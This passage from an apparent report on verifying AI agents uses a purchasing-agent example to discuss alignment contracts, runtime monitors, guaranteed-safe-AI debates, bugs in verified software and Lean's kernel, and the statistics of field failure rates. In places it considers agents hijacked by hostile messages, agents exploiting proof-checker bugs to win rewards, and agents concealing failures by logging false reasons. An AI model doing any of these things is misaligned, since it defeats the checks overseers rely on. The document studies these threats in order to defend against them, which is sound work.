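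The company could make the specification stricter. If staff enter the quantity in a number field, the checker can block any order with a different quantity, and engineers can prove that a request for four chairs never produces an order for forty. But this works only because the form replaces free text. A request for "enough chairs for the new meeting room" contains no number to compare, and even with the form, an employee who types 40 by mistake will get forty chairs.

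Because the proof leaves out the language model, the company can install next year's model without repeating it, and the proof holds whether or not the model can recognise a test. It therefore establishes that the spending limit carries over to other models, which the benchmark results could not.

### Alignment contracts

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, turn this kind of argument into a general framework. They developed it for agents that test computer security, but it applies to any agent whose effects on the outside world software can record and block. Each attempted effect, such as placing an order, becomes an event with a type, details, a time and the name of the agent responsible. A contract then has eight parts:

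C = ⟨S, E_allow, E_forbid, B, D, Res, cost, flows⟩

| Part | What it states | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| S | Permitted targets | Suppliers on the approved list |
| E_allow | Permitted effects | Orders for goods in the catalogue |
| E_forbid | Prohibited effects, which override E_allow | Orders for gift cards |
| Res | Resources with a limit | Spending on each open request |
| cost | How much of a resource an event uses | The order's total in euros |
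| B | The limit for each resource | €20,000 per request |
| flows | What information an event discloses, and to whom | A delivery address, to the supplier |
| D | Permitted disclosures | Delivery addresses, but not employees' bank details |

A monitor, which does the rule checker's job, admits an event only if it passes five tests. Its target must be in scope, its effect must be allowed and must not be forbidden, what it uses, added to everything used earlier, must stay within every budget, and the contract must permit each disclosure. If the event fails any test, the monitor denies it and the effect doesn't happen.

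The main theorem states that, for every finite sequence P of proposed events,

Run_C(P) ⊨ C

Run_C(P) is the sequence of events that the monitor lets through, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof is the same induction as for the spending limit. Because P can be any sequence, the theorem holds whether the model is confused, taken over by a hostile supplier's message, or deliberately trying to break the rules.

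The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of the monitor, so the paper is more useful for its account of what must be true before the theorem applies to a real system. The most important condition is the Effect Observability Assumption, which requires that every relevant effect appear as an event and that the monitor rule on it before it happens. For the purchasing agent, each event must also describe its order correctly. If the recorded total omits delivery charges, a €19,900 order with €300 for delivery exceeds the limit even though the monitor did what the contract required.

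Lean checked the formal core of David and colleagues' paper, including the main theorem. It did not check that any real deployment meets the assumptions, and they present meeting them as an obligation for whoever builds the system. They worked out by hand, without Lean, how long each check takes. With running totals, that time doesn't grow with the number of past orders.

They also prove a result that would help a company with several sets of rules. Suppose the finance department and the laboratory's safety office each write a contract. The combined contract permits only what both permit, forbids whatever either forbids and uses the lower of each pair of budgets. Any record that satisfies the combined contract also satisfies both originals, provided the originals track the same resources, costs and disclosures. If finance counts tax in an order's cost and the safety office doesn't, the theorem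 gives no assurance.

David and colleagues say that their framework "does not solve agent alignment". The monitor has access to a model's orders but not its reasons for placing them, so the theorem supports a guarantee claim, not a disposition claim. The paper doesn't include a working monitor or measure how much useful work an agent can still do under a strict contract, which a company would need to build and run the monitor to learn.

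### Guaranteed safe AI

A spending limit concerns the messages that leave the company's software. People often care more about what happens afterwards, in the laboratory or the warehouse. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods for giving guarantees about such effects. Their systems have three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
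- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

For example, suppose fire regulations allow the laboratory to store at most 200 litres of solvent. It has 120 litres on the shelves and 40 litres on order. The world model assumes that the stock records are correct, that solvent enters the store only by delivery, and that suppliers never deliver more than the company ordered. It can't predict how much solvent the chemists will use, so it allows for the possibility that they use none. The verifier therefore approves a new order of x litres only if

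120 + 40 + x ≤ 200

so the agent may order up to 40 litres more. According to the world model, the store can't exceed its limit however much or little the chemists use. Computer scientists call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it includes everything that can really happen along with some things that won't. Caution has a cost. If the chemists use 60 litres before the deliveries arrive, the store will hold only 140 litres, and the laboratory could safely have ordered more.

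The guarantee can also be a probability. Suppose the world model assumes that the probability of a supplier delivering too much is at most 1 in 10,000 per delivery. Over ten deliveries, the chance of at least one such error is then at most 1 in 1,000. If the world model is wrong and the real rate is 1 in 100, with independent errors, the chance is nearly 10%, even though the calculation was correct.

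Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed" for claims of very different strength: a proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate with more computation. They also want the specification to reflect a level of risk that society has agreed on, ideally through collective deliberation, and the world model to include every future effect relevant to that specification.

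They argue that critical systems need this because testing is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways past its safeguards within a day of its release. A million miles without a failure is good evidence about a self-driving car's next million only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

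The bridges are good evidence for the value of theory, but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge engineers combine calculations with material tests and generous safety margins, and they learn from collapses. The paper accepts that a case for safety can use both theoretical and empirical arguments.

### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

Critics object that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and nobody has an exact description of the physical world. Engineers verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the spacecraft would land. Defenders reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if its assumptions are cautious, as the solvent model's are when it allows for chemists who use nothing. They would also add a monitor that switches to a simpler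 backup system when events diverge from the model's predictions. This is a good answer where people know which assumptions are cautious. But no proof can show that suppliers never deliver too much, so the company would have to learn that from its delivery records.

The most serious harms may also be too complicated to model. Critics argue that predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating an entire human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Defenders would ask only whether the virus could enter a human cell. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence unless the answer was a definite no, though it would also refuse some useful gene therapies. They concede that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safe conversation formally. The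 same limitation applies to much of the purchasing agent's work, which consists of interpreting what people write.

A related objection is that precise predictions need precise data about the starting conditions, which nobody has for a human body or brain. Defenders answer that a bound needs much less data. The solvent calculation, for example, requires a correct stock count but no information about the chemists' plans.

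The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Critics expected it to be useful for writing proofs but doubted that it would soon help people build models of the world. Defenders expected it to help with both, with human experts auditing the models. Anthropic's results confirm that AI can help write proofs, as both sides expected. They don't settle whether it will soon help people model the world, because software is the easiest thing to model. A program's code already specifies precisely what it does, and no comparable description of a virus exists.

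Even a correct proof is useful to outsiders only if it describes the machine they are using. Critics doubt that anyone could confirm this without continuously inspecting the hardware and software. Defenders suggest combining tamper-resistant hardware with cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system. That would make the check practical, but outsiders would then have to trust the hardware.

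Some critics complain that advocates justify the research by the dangers of very capable, general AI but demonstrate its feasibility with narrow, well-understood systems. Defenders agree that each application would be narrow, but argue that many such guarantees, especially for the software that runs critical infrastructure, would limit the harm that a dangerous AI or its users could do. This is a reasonable case for the research, but it mostly concerns protecting the systems that an AI might attack, and does not show that the AI itself is safe.

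### What the impossibility results rule out

Some researchers argue that verifying advanced AI is mathematically impossible. Their arguments go back to the 1930s and can be adapted to the purchasing agent.

Suppose a vendor sells a program, V, that reads the code of any purchasing system and always reports correctly whether the system will ever send an order above €20,000. A programmer could write a purchasing system that runs V on its own code and then does the opposite of what V predicts. It sends an order for €30,000 if V predicts no order above the limit, and orders nothing if V predicts one. V is wrong either way, so a program like V cannot exist.

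*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to show that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether its outputs will always meet a given standard. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. The result is a case of Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

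If the programmer's contrary system is placed behind the company's rule checker, the checker blocks the €30,000 order it proposes. The proof about the whole system is as short as before and doesn't require V. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the company's engineers only need a proof about one system, which they designed to make the proof easy.

Melo and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, or adding a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a safe default. They point out that the hard part in practice is defining what is acceptable. David and colleagues also prove that if an agent can acquire tools written in a general programming language, no procedure can decide in advance, for every tool, whether it will ever attempt something forbidden. They show that a monitor can still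 block a forbidden action when a tool attempts it.

Papers published in 2026 extend the negative results. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) summarises a proof by Agarwal that the general verification problem is undecidable for systems able to run arbitrary programs. For simpler neural networks it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Großmann is sceptical that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but notes that these results describe the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

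Whether exhaustive checking is practical depends on which system is being checked. If the rule checker receives an order's total as a 32-bit number, there are about 4.3 billion possible totals, and a computer can try them all. A request of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, a number with more than 2,400 digits. That number is finite, but far too large for every request to be tried on the language model.

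In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no method can certify highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. The paper answers the objection that real computers are finite with Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary statement is true of all finite structures. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can, in principle, settle the question for one fixed finite system, and the company has only one system to verify.

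The paper's second main result concerns systems that modify themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate, but this is too strong as a general statement. The company could retrain its language model every night and the spending limit would still hold, as long as retraining couldn't alter the rule checker or the route that orders take. Later in the paper, Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem may not apply to a design that permits only certain changes, though such a system loses some of its ability to improve itself.

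Hasan (2026) makes another of these arguments in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concluding that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviour once it is complex enough. This doesn't follow from what Hasan proves. Hasan measures the complexity of a piece of behaviour by the length of the shortest program that could output a record of it, and proves that, for any n above some threshold, no formal system can prove that a record both complies with a policy and has a complexity greater than n. The obstacle is proving that the record is complex, which a verifier doesn't need to do. For example, if an order for €4,000 has a million random characters attached, its record is almost certainly very complex, but the rule checker can still confirm at once that the total is below €20,000.

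Hasan's practical recommendation is still sensible. An AI system could attach a proof of compliance to each action, and a simple program could check it. The purchasing agent would then have to prove that each order complies before sending it, so nobody would need to predict all its orders in advance.

### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a large attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme. Its original plan, published in early 2024 with Dalrymple as director, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme also meant to use that success to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

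The plan changed in November 2025, when ARIA cancelled its competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants.

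Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives the same reason and adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for specialised AI into open-source modelling and proof tools that fleets of AI agents could use.

Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, because he expected work on software to produce results sooner and AI was making sophisticated attacks available to more people. There was also a precedent in a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed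 helicopter. The effort needed to prove such software correct has historically grown steeply with its size, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

ARIA still hopes the programme will reach energy, transport and medical devices, and neither of its reasons is that guarantees about the physical world turned out to be impossible. But the first demonstrations will be in software, where critics already accepted that proofs work, so their success won't settle the argument about world models. Some work on physical systems continues. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

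As AI finds more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit. The programme is therefore funding tools for finding hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. Critics also asked how a regulator or customer can know that a proof describes the system in front of them, and the programme lists this problem as unsolved.

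## Errors that remain after a system has been proved correct

A correct proof shows that a formal model meets a specification. The running system can still fail because of an error in one of four places.

| Where the error is | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| The specification | The proof limits the price before tax, but the company meant the price with tax |
| Code that the proof does not cover | The program that reads suppliers' messages takes "€19.500" to mean nineteen and a half euros |
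| The trusted base | The database sometimes returns an old running total |
| The proof checker | A bug makes it accept a false proof that the limit holds |

The proof checker is part of the trusted base, and if it has a bug, the theorem may be false. A fault in the database, by contrast, leaves the theorem true but means that it doesn't describe the running system.

Researchers have looked for all four kinds of error in verified compilers, servers and cryptographic libraries, none of which is an alignment architecture. But a rule checker that has been proved correct can fail in the same ways, because it is ordinary verified software.

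### A specification that omits a requirement

IronFleet is a verified program that keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that a service survives if one crashes. Networks sometimes lose messages, and a client that gets no reply sends its request again. If the request was "add 1 to the counter", the servers must recognise the repeat, or they will add 2. IronFleet's code recognises such repeats. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested whether the proof required this feature by changing seven lines to switch it off, and the altered program still passed when they ran the verifier again.

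IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The original program did so anyway, so the gap had done no harm, but if a programmer had broken this feature by accident, the proof would not have caught it. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not regard it as a bug, because they had known about it, their definition of correctness did not include this requirement, and applications could filter out repeats themselves. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

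Another system, Chapar, had an example photo-sharing program that was supposed to check that nobody could see a post before its photo had arrived. The check tested for the post instead of the photo, and the program ran it only when the post was there, so it could never fail.

Fonseca and colleagues turned the IronFleet experiment into a tool that automatically disables pieces of a program and reruns the proof. If the proof still passes without a piece that matters, the specification is probably missing a requirement.

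### lean-zip: an unverified parser and a faulty runtime

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker. In early 2026, ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a file compression library, and to prove theorems about it. One of the main theorems, in simplified notation, is

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for all data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, summed up the achievement in a March talk, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, as "Not tested. Proved." On its own, however, the theorem would also be true of a library that returned all data unchanged, without compressing anything. The agents therefore also proved theorems about the compression format.

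In April, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing it wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory faults, such as writing outside the space reserved for some data, in the verified code, but they found two faults elsewhere.

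A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file it contains. The archive parser in lean-zip, which no theorem covered, used this number without comparing it with the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit computer does this addition modulo 2⁶⁴. If an archive states the largest possible size, n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is

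(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the fault, and Lean's developers soon prepared a fix. Lean-zip's theorems couldn't have ruled out this fault, because they all assume that the runtime works.

The fuzzers found faults in the parser and the runtime, so they could detect such errors, which makes the clean result for the verified code more informative. But the theorems don't fully explain that result, because Lean's type system prevents most memory faults even in code without theorems. The fuzzers were also looking mainly for crashes and memory faults, not for files that changed in the round trip, so they tested the language and the unproved parts more severely than the round-trip theorem.

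### CompCert, seL4 and verified servers

A test of the verified compiler CompCert came closer to checking what its developers had proved. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and CompCert's theorems state that its translation preserves the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. The team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested at some point produced a wrong program without reporting an error.

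The team found six bugs that made CompCert give wrong answers, all in its front end, the unverified part that first interprets the source code. One made a compiled program treat −1 as greater than 1. Two further bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. CompCert generated numbers that didn't fit, and the next program in the chain rejected them.

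Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rewrite programs to run faster, after about six years of processor time, though they had found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

In the same study, Yang and colleagues pointed out that a faulty compiler could undermine a proof like the one for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart). The kernel's developers had proved its C source code correct, but the processor runs a compiled version. A verified compiler makes it safer to assume that this version matches the source, but the result then depends on the compiler's own assumptions about C and about the processor.

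In their study of IronFleet, Chapar and a third system, Verdi, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools, two of which could make the verifier pass an incorrect program
- 2 in specifications, described above

They found no bugs in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, which were the main subject of the proofs, despite searching for more than eight months. The bugs they found elsewhere were serious. For example, Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. A Verdi server could also crash when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The code that crashed was generated from a verified function, but the proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

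The study focused on the systems' own code and specifications, so its counts can't show how often operating systems or hardware undermine a proof. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that a fair comparison would test which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study didn't make that comparison, but it does show that the proved protocols withstood a long search by people who wanted to find faults.

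### The dispute over libcrux

Users of a verified program need to know which parts of it the proof covers. In February 2026, this was the subject of a public dispute about libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) objected to Cryspen advertising the library as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance", and reported vulnerabilities in it and related libraries. One vulnerability was a 32-bit counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, causing the encryption to reuse a number that must never repeat.

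In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that a library can use formal verification and still have bugs. The proofs cover only certain modules, and developers still have to test the rest and trust the compilers and proof tools. Bhargavan cited nine years of experience with HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of code from verified sources, but most bug reports from users involved roughly 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. The developers had also found two mistakes in the library's specifications. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code in libcrux.

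Symbolic Software answered the same day with three errors, two in specifications and one in a proof. One specification error concerned a step in ML-KEM, an encryption standard, that calculates 3,329x / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and rounds down:

⌊(3,329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead, a constant that belongs in the reverse operation. For d = 4 and x = 1, the correct answer is 208, but the specification gives 312. Symbolic Software slightly overstated the error by claiming the formulas disagree on every input. For d = 11 they agree on about two thirds of inputs, though they always disagree for the smaller values of d in the standard.

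The library's code used the correct formula. Checking the proof that the code matched the specification would have exposed the mistake, but Cryspen's build settings accepted the proof without checking it. The error in the proof, a false statement that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit, survived because the default settings skipped slow proofs. Cryspen's documentation still listed both modules as verified.

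Bhargavan's claim about the code is consistent with these three findings, because the code gave the right answers. But Cryspen can't credit verification for those answers, since nobody had completed the proofs. Symbolic Software was therefore right that Cryspen had promised too much in its documentation. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen was revising the documentation to state its guarantees more precisely.

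The vulnerabilities with the clearest consequences for users were in unverified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

In April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* extended the criticism to Hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into a form suitable for proofs. If the translation is wrong, a correct proof applies to a different program from the one people run. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, cite an analysis that found such differences for some kinds of code. They used Hax only on simple functions that it translates reliably.

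### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean's kernel is the part that checks proofs. In July and August 2026, researchers found several bugs that could make it accept a false proof. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. Exploiting that bug required a malicious program running alongside the kernel, and such a program could already make Lean accept a false proof in cruder ways.

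Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The kernel accepted the proof even though it was invalid. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short example and reported the bug, and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour. De Moura explained the cause in an August postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel is supposed to check that every expression has the right type, for example that a number appears where a definition calls for one. In certain nested definitions, an unused parameter disappeared before the kernel checked it. An invalid expression in that position could produce a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, used the bug to "prove" that 0 = 1.

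The bug in Lean's kernel doesn't put established machine-checked results in doubt. When someone writes a proof in the ordinary way, Lean's front end catches the invalid expression before it reaches the kernel. Someone could exploit the bug only by writing a program that bypassed the front end. The mathematical theory behind Lean was sound, and anyone can recheck an old proof with the repaired kernel.

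Kumar's file also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but the file exploited an unrelated one, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the kernel bug became known. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs to succeed, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. Comparator is a tool for checking proofs from people or programs that might be dishonest. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, its guarantee requires only that one of the two kernels be correct when nanoda is switched on.

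If two proof checkers each accept 1% of false proofs and their errors are independent, both will accept only about 1 false proof in 10,000. The rate is higher if the checkers share code or design. Lean4lean, for example, had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. The rate is also higher if the person or AI system writing the false proof can study both checkers and look for a combination of bugs that gets past both.

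Lean's developers then strengthened the kernel. Lean (2026) lists a dozen kernel changes in the version of 10 August, some repairs and others extra precautions. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, is using Lean to prove that a Lean checker is correct, which has already exposed one bug. By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, was comparing about three dozen checkers. The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs in its collection. That collection can't include tricks nobody has thought of, but anyone who wants more assurance can run a proof through several checkers.

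A proof can also use an option that enlarges the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a text function that gave one answer in Lean's logic and another when compiled. The researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel had no bug, but the proof used an option that makes Lean trust compiled code, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed this. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

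The reliability of checkers matters more when AI systems write the proofs. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." If the purchasing agent had to prove that each order was allowed, as Hasan recommends, training that rewarded the agent for accepted proofs could also reward it for finding bugs in the checker. The company would then have more reason than a mathematician writing proofs in good faith to use several independent checkers.

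### A spending proof without a monthly limit

Across these cases, verification removed whole classes of error from the code it covered. The remaining errors were mostly in specifications, assumptions and connecting code. This partly reflects where people looked, but two of the teams searched the verified parts at length and found almost nothing. A company with a proved rule checker should therefore spend most of its remaining effort on what the proof assumes.

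Suppose engineers have proved that no order above €20,000 reaches a supplier. The finance department has a budget of €60,000 a month for supplies, but nobody told the engineers. A fault in the stock records makes it look as if the laboratory has run out of gloves, so every morning the stock software files a new request and the agent orders €4,800 worth of gloves. After 13 working days it has spent €62,400, which is over the budget, but the theorem is still true. No manager sees the orders, because each is below the €5,000 review threshold. The per-request limit described earlier doesn't help either, because each order belongs to a new request.

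A second proof checker would not find this error, because the proof is valid. Disabling parts of the program, as Fonseca and colleagues did, would not find it either, because that method reveals requirements that the code meets and the specification omits, and here both omit the monthly limit. Someone who knows about the budget has to notice the omission. The engineers can make this more likely by generating sample months of orders that the specification allows and asking the finance department whether each is acceptable.

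Once they know about the budget, the engineers can add a monthly total, M. The rule checker now passes an order costing c only if

c ≤ 20,000 and M + c ≤ 60,000

It then adds c to M, and it resets M to zero at the start of each month. The same kind of induction as before proves that M never exceeds €60,000.

The new proof depends on new assumptions. If the computer's clock is wrong, M may return to zero too early. If the checker crashes and restarts with M at zero, the agent can spend another €60,000 that month. The engineers can test for both problems by changing the clock and cutting the power during a trial. They also need to ask whether staff ever order supplies by telephone, because those orders come out of the same budget without passing through the checker.

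## Field data: what a record of use can and cannot rule out

Field data are records of what a system does in ordinary use. The requests are real, so there is no test for the model to recognise. Field data can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. For example, no proof or test covered the missing monthly limit, but the finance department would have noticed it once the glove bills arrived.

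It takes five steps to turn such a record into evidence.

| Step | What it involves | What can go wrong for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Counting the occasions on which the system could have failed | The count includes sessions in which someone only looked up a price |
| Detection | Noticing the failures | A department keeps 40 chairs it didn't need and tells nobody |
| Classification | Deciding which events are failures, and how serious they are | Staff record an unwanted order as an ordinary return |
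| Counting | Turning the events into a rate | A purchase split into five orders is five failures in one report and one in another |
| Inference | Drawing a conclusion about the true rate or its cause | The company takes "no reported failures" to mean "no failures" |

Even a crash rate is easy to get wrong, because it can count either crashes or the vehicles in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles of driving but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a similar example on its *Waymo Safety Impact* page to explain the common mistake of mixing the two measures. Its own figures count vehicles in crashes, while official summaries often count crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the two directly makes driverless cars look nearly twice as dangerous as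 they are.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vendor sells the purchasing agent to many companies and has a record of one million sessions, each covering one request, without a single unwanted order. If every session fails independently with probability p, the probability of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

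(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Suppose a shopping agent completes one million sessions without placing an unwanted order. By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 per million. At 100 million sessions a year, that rate would mean about 300 unwanted orders. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the record can't establish that.

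The calculation assumes that the vendor detects every failure. If the vendor detects only a fraction d of them, a session produces a detected failure with probability pd, and the bound rises to 3/(nd). If the vendor detects half of all failures, the bound is 6 per million, or 600 failures in 100 million sessions.

The vendor can estimate d, the probability of detecting a failure, by planting faults, as in the field study of the purchasing manager, but d depends on the kind of failure. Staff will notice forty chairs in a corridor sooner than a slightly wrong grade of solvent. If the agent conceals some of its failures, for example by logging a false reason for an order, d may be close to zero for those failures, and a clean record then gives no useful bound on how often they happen.

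### Extremely low failure rates

The rule of three makes it impractical to demonstrate very low failure rates by running a system and waiting. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works this out for software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a program would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Engineers who ran ten copies around the clock could expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

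Fixing bugs as they are found and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Later bugs take longer to find because they cause failures less often. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

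Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no other information should expect after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their model of complete ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after a million sessions without a failure, there is a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next million. The same assumptions give a 95% upper bound of 3/t₀ on the failure rate, which matches the rule of three.

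Someone who starts with good reasons to trust the system can conclude more from a record of use, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours before its first failure, but they can test it for only 1,000 hours. They need to believe the claim almost as firmly before the test as after it. A proof could provide that prior confidence that the purchasing agent will stay within its spending limit, but not that its orders will be sensible.

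Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can run ten tests a second, they can test it to the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months. The purchasing agent is closer to this case than to flight software, because a computer can replay requests much faster than staff write them. But a replay is still a test, with the cues that a model might recognise, and something has to judge whether each order was right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the debate and wrote that once computers make long simulated tests easy to run, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the judge of correct answers can be trusted. They also denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

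### How far a driverless car must drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

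Real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes, and estimating their death rate to within 20% takes far longer because it requires observing (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support a claim about the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that the cars' death rate was low enough.

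In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, a researcher objected that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Developers take many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. The objection is fair, but the researcher accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the answer depends heavily on how much of that earlier confidence was justified.

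### What the driverless record shows
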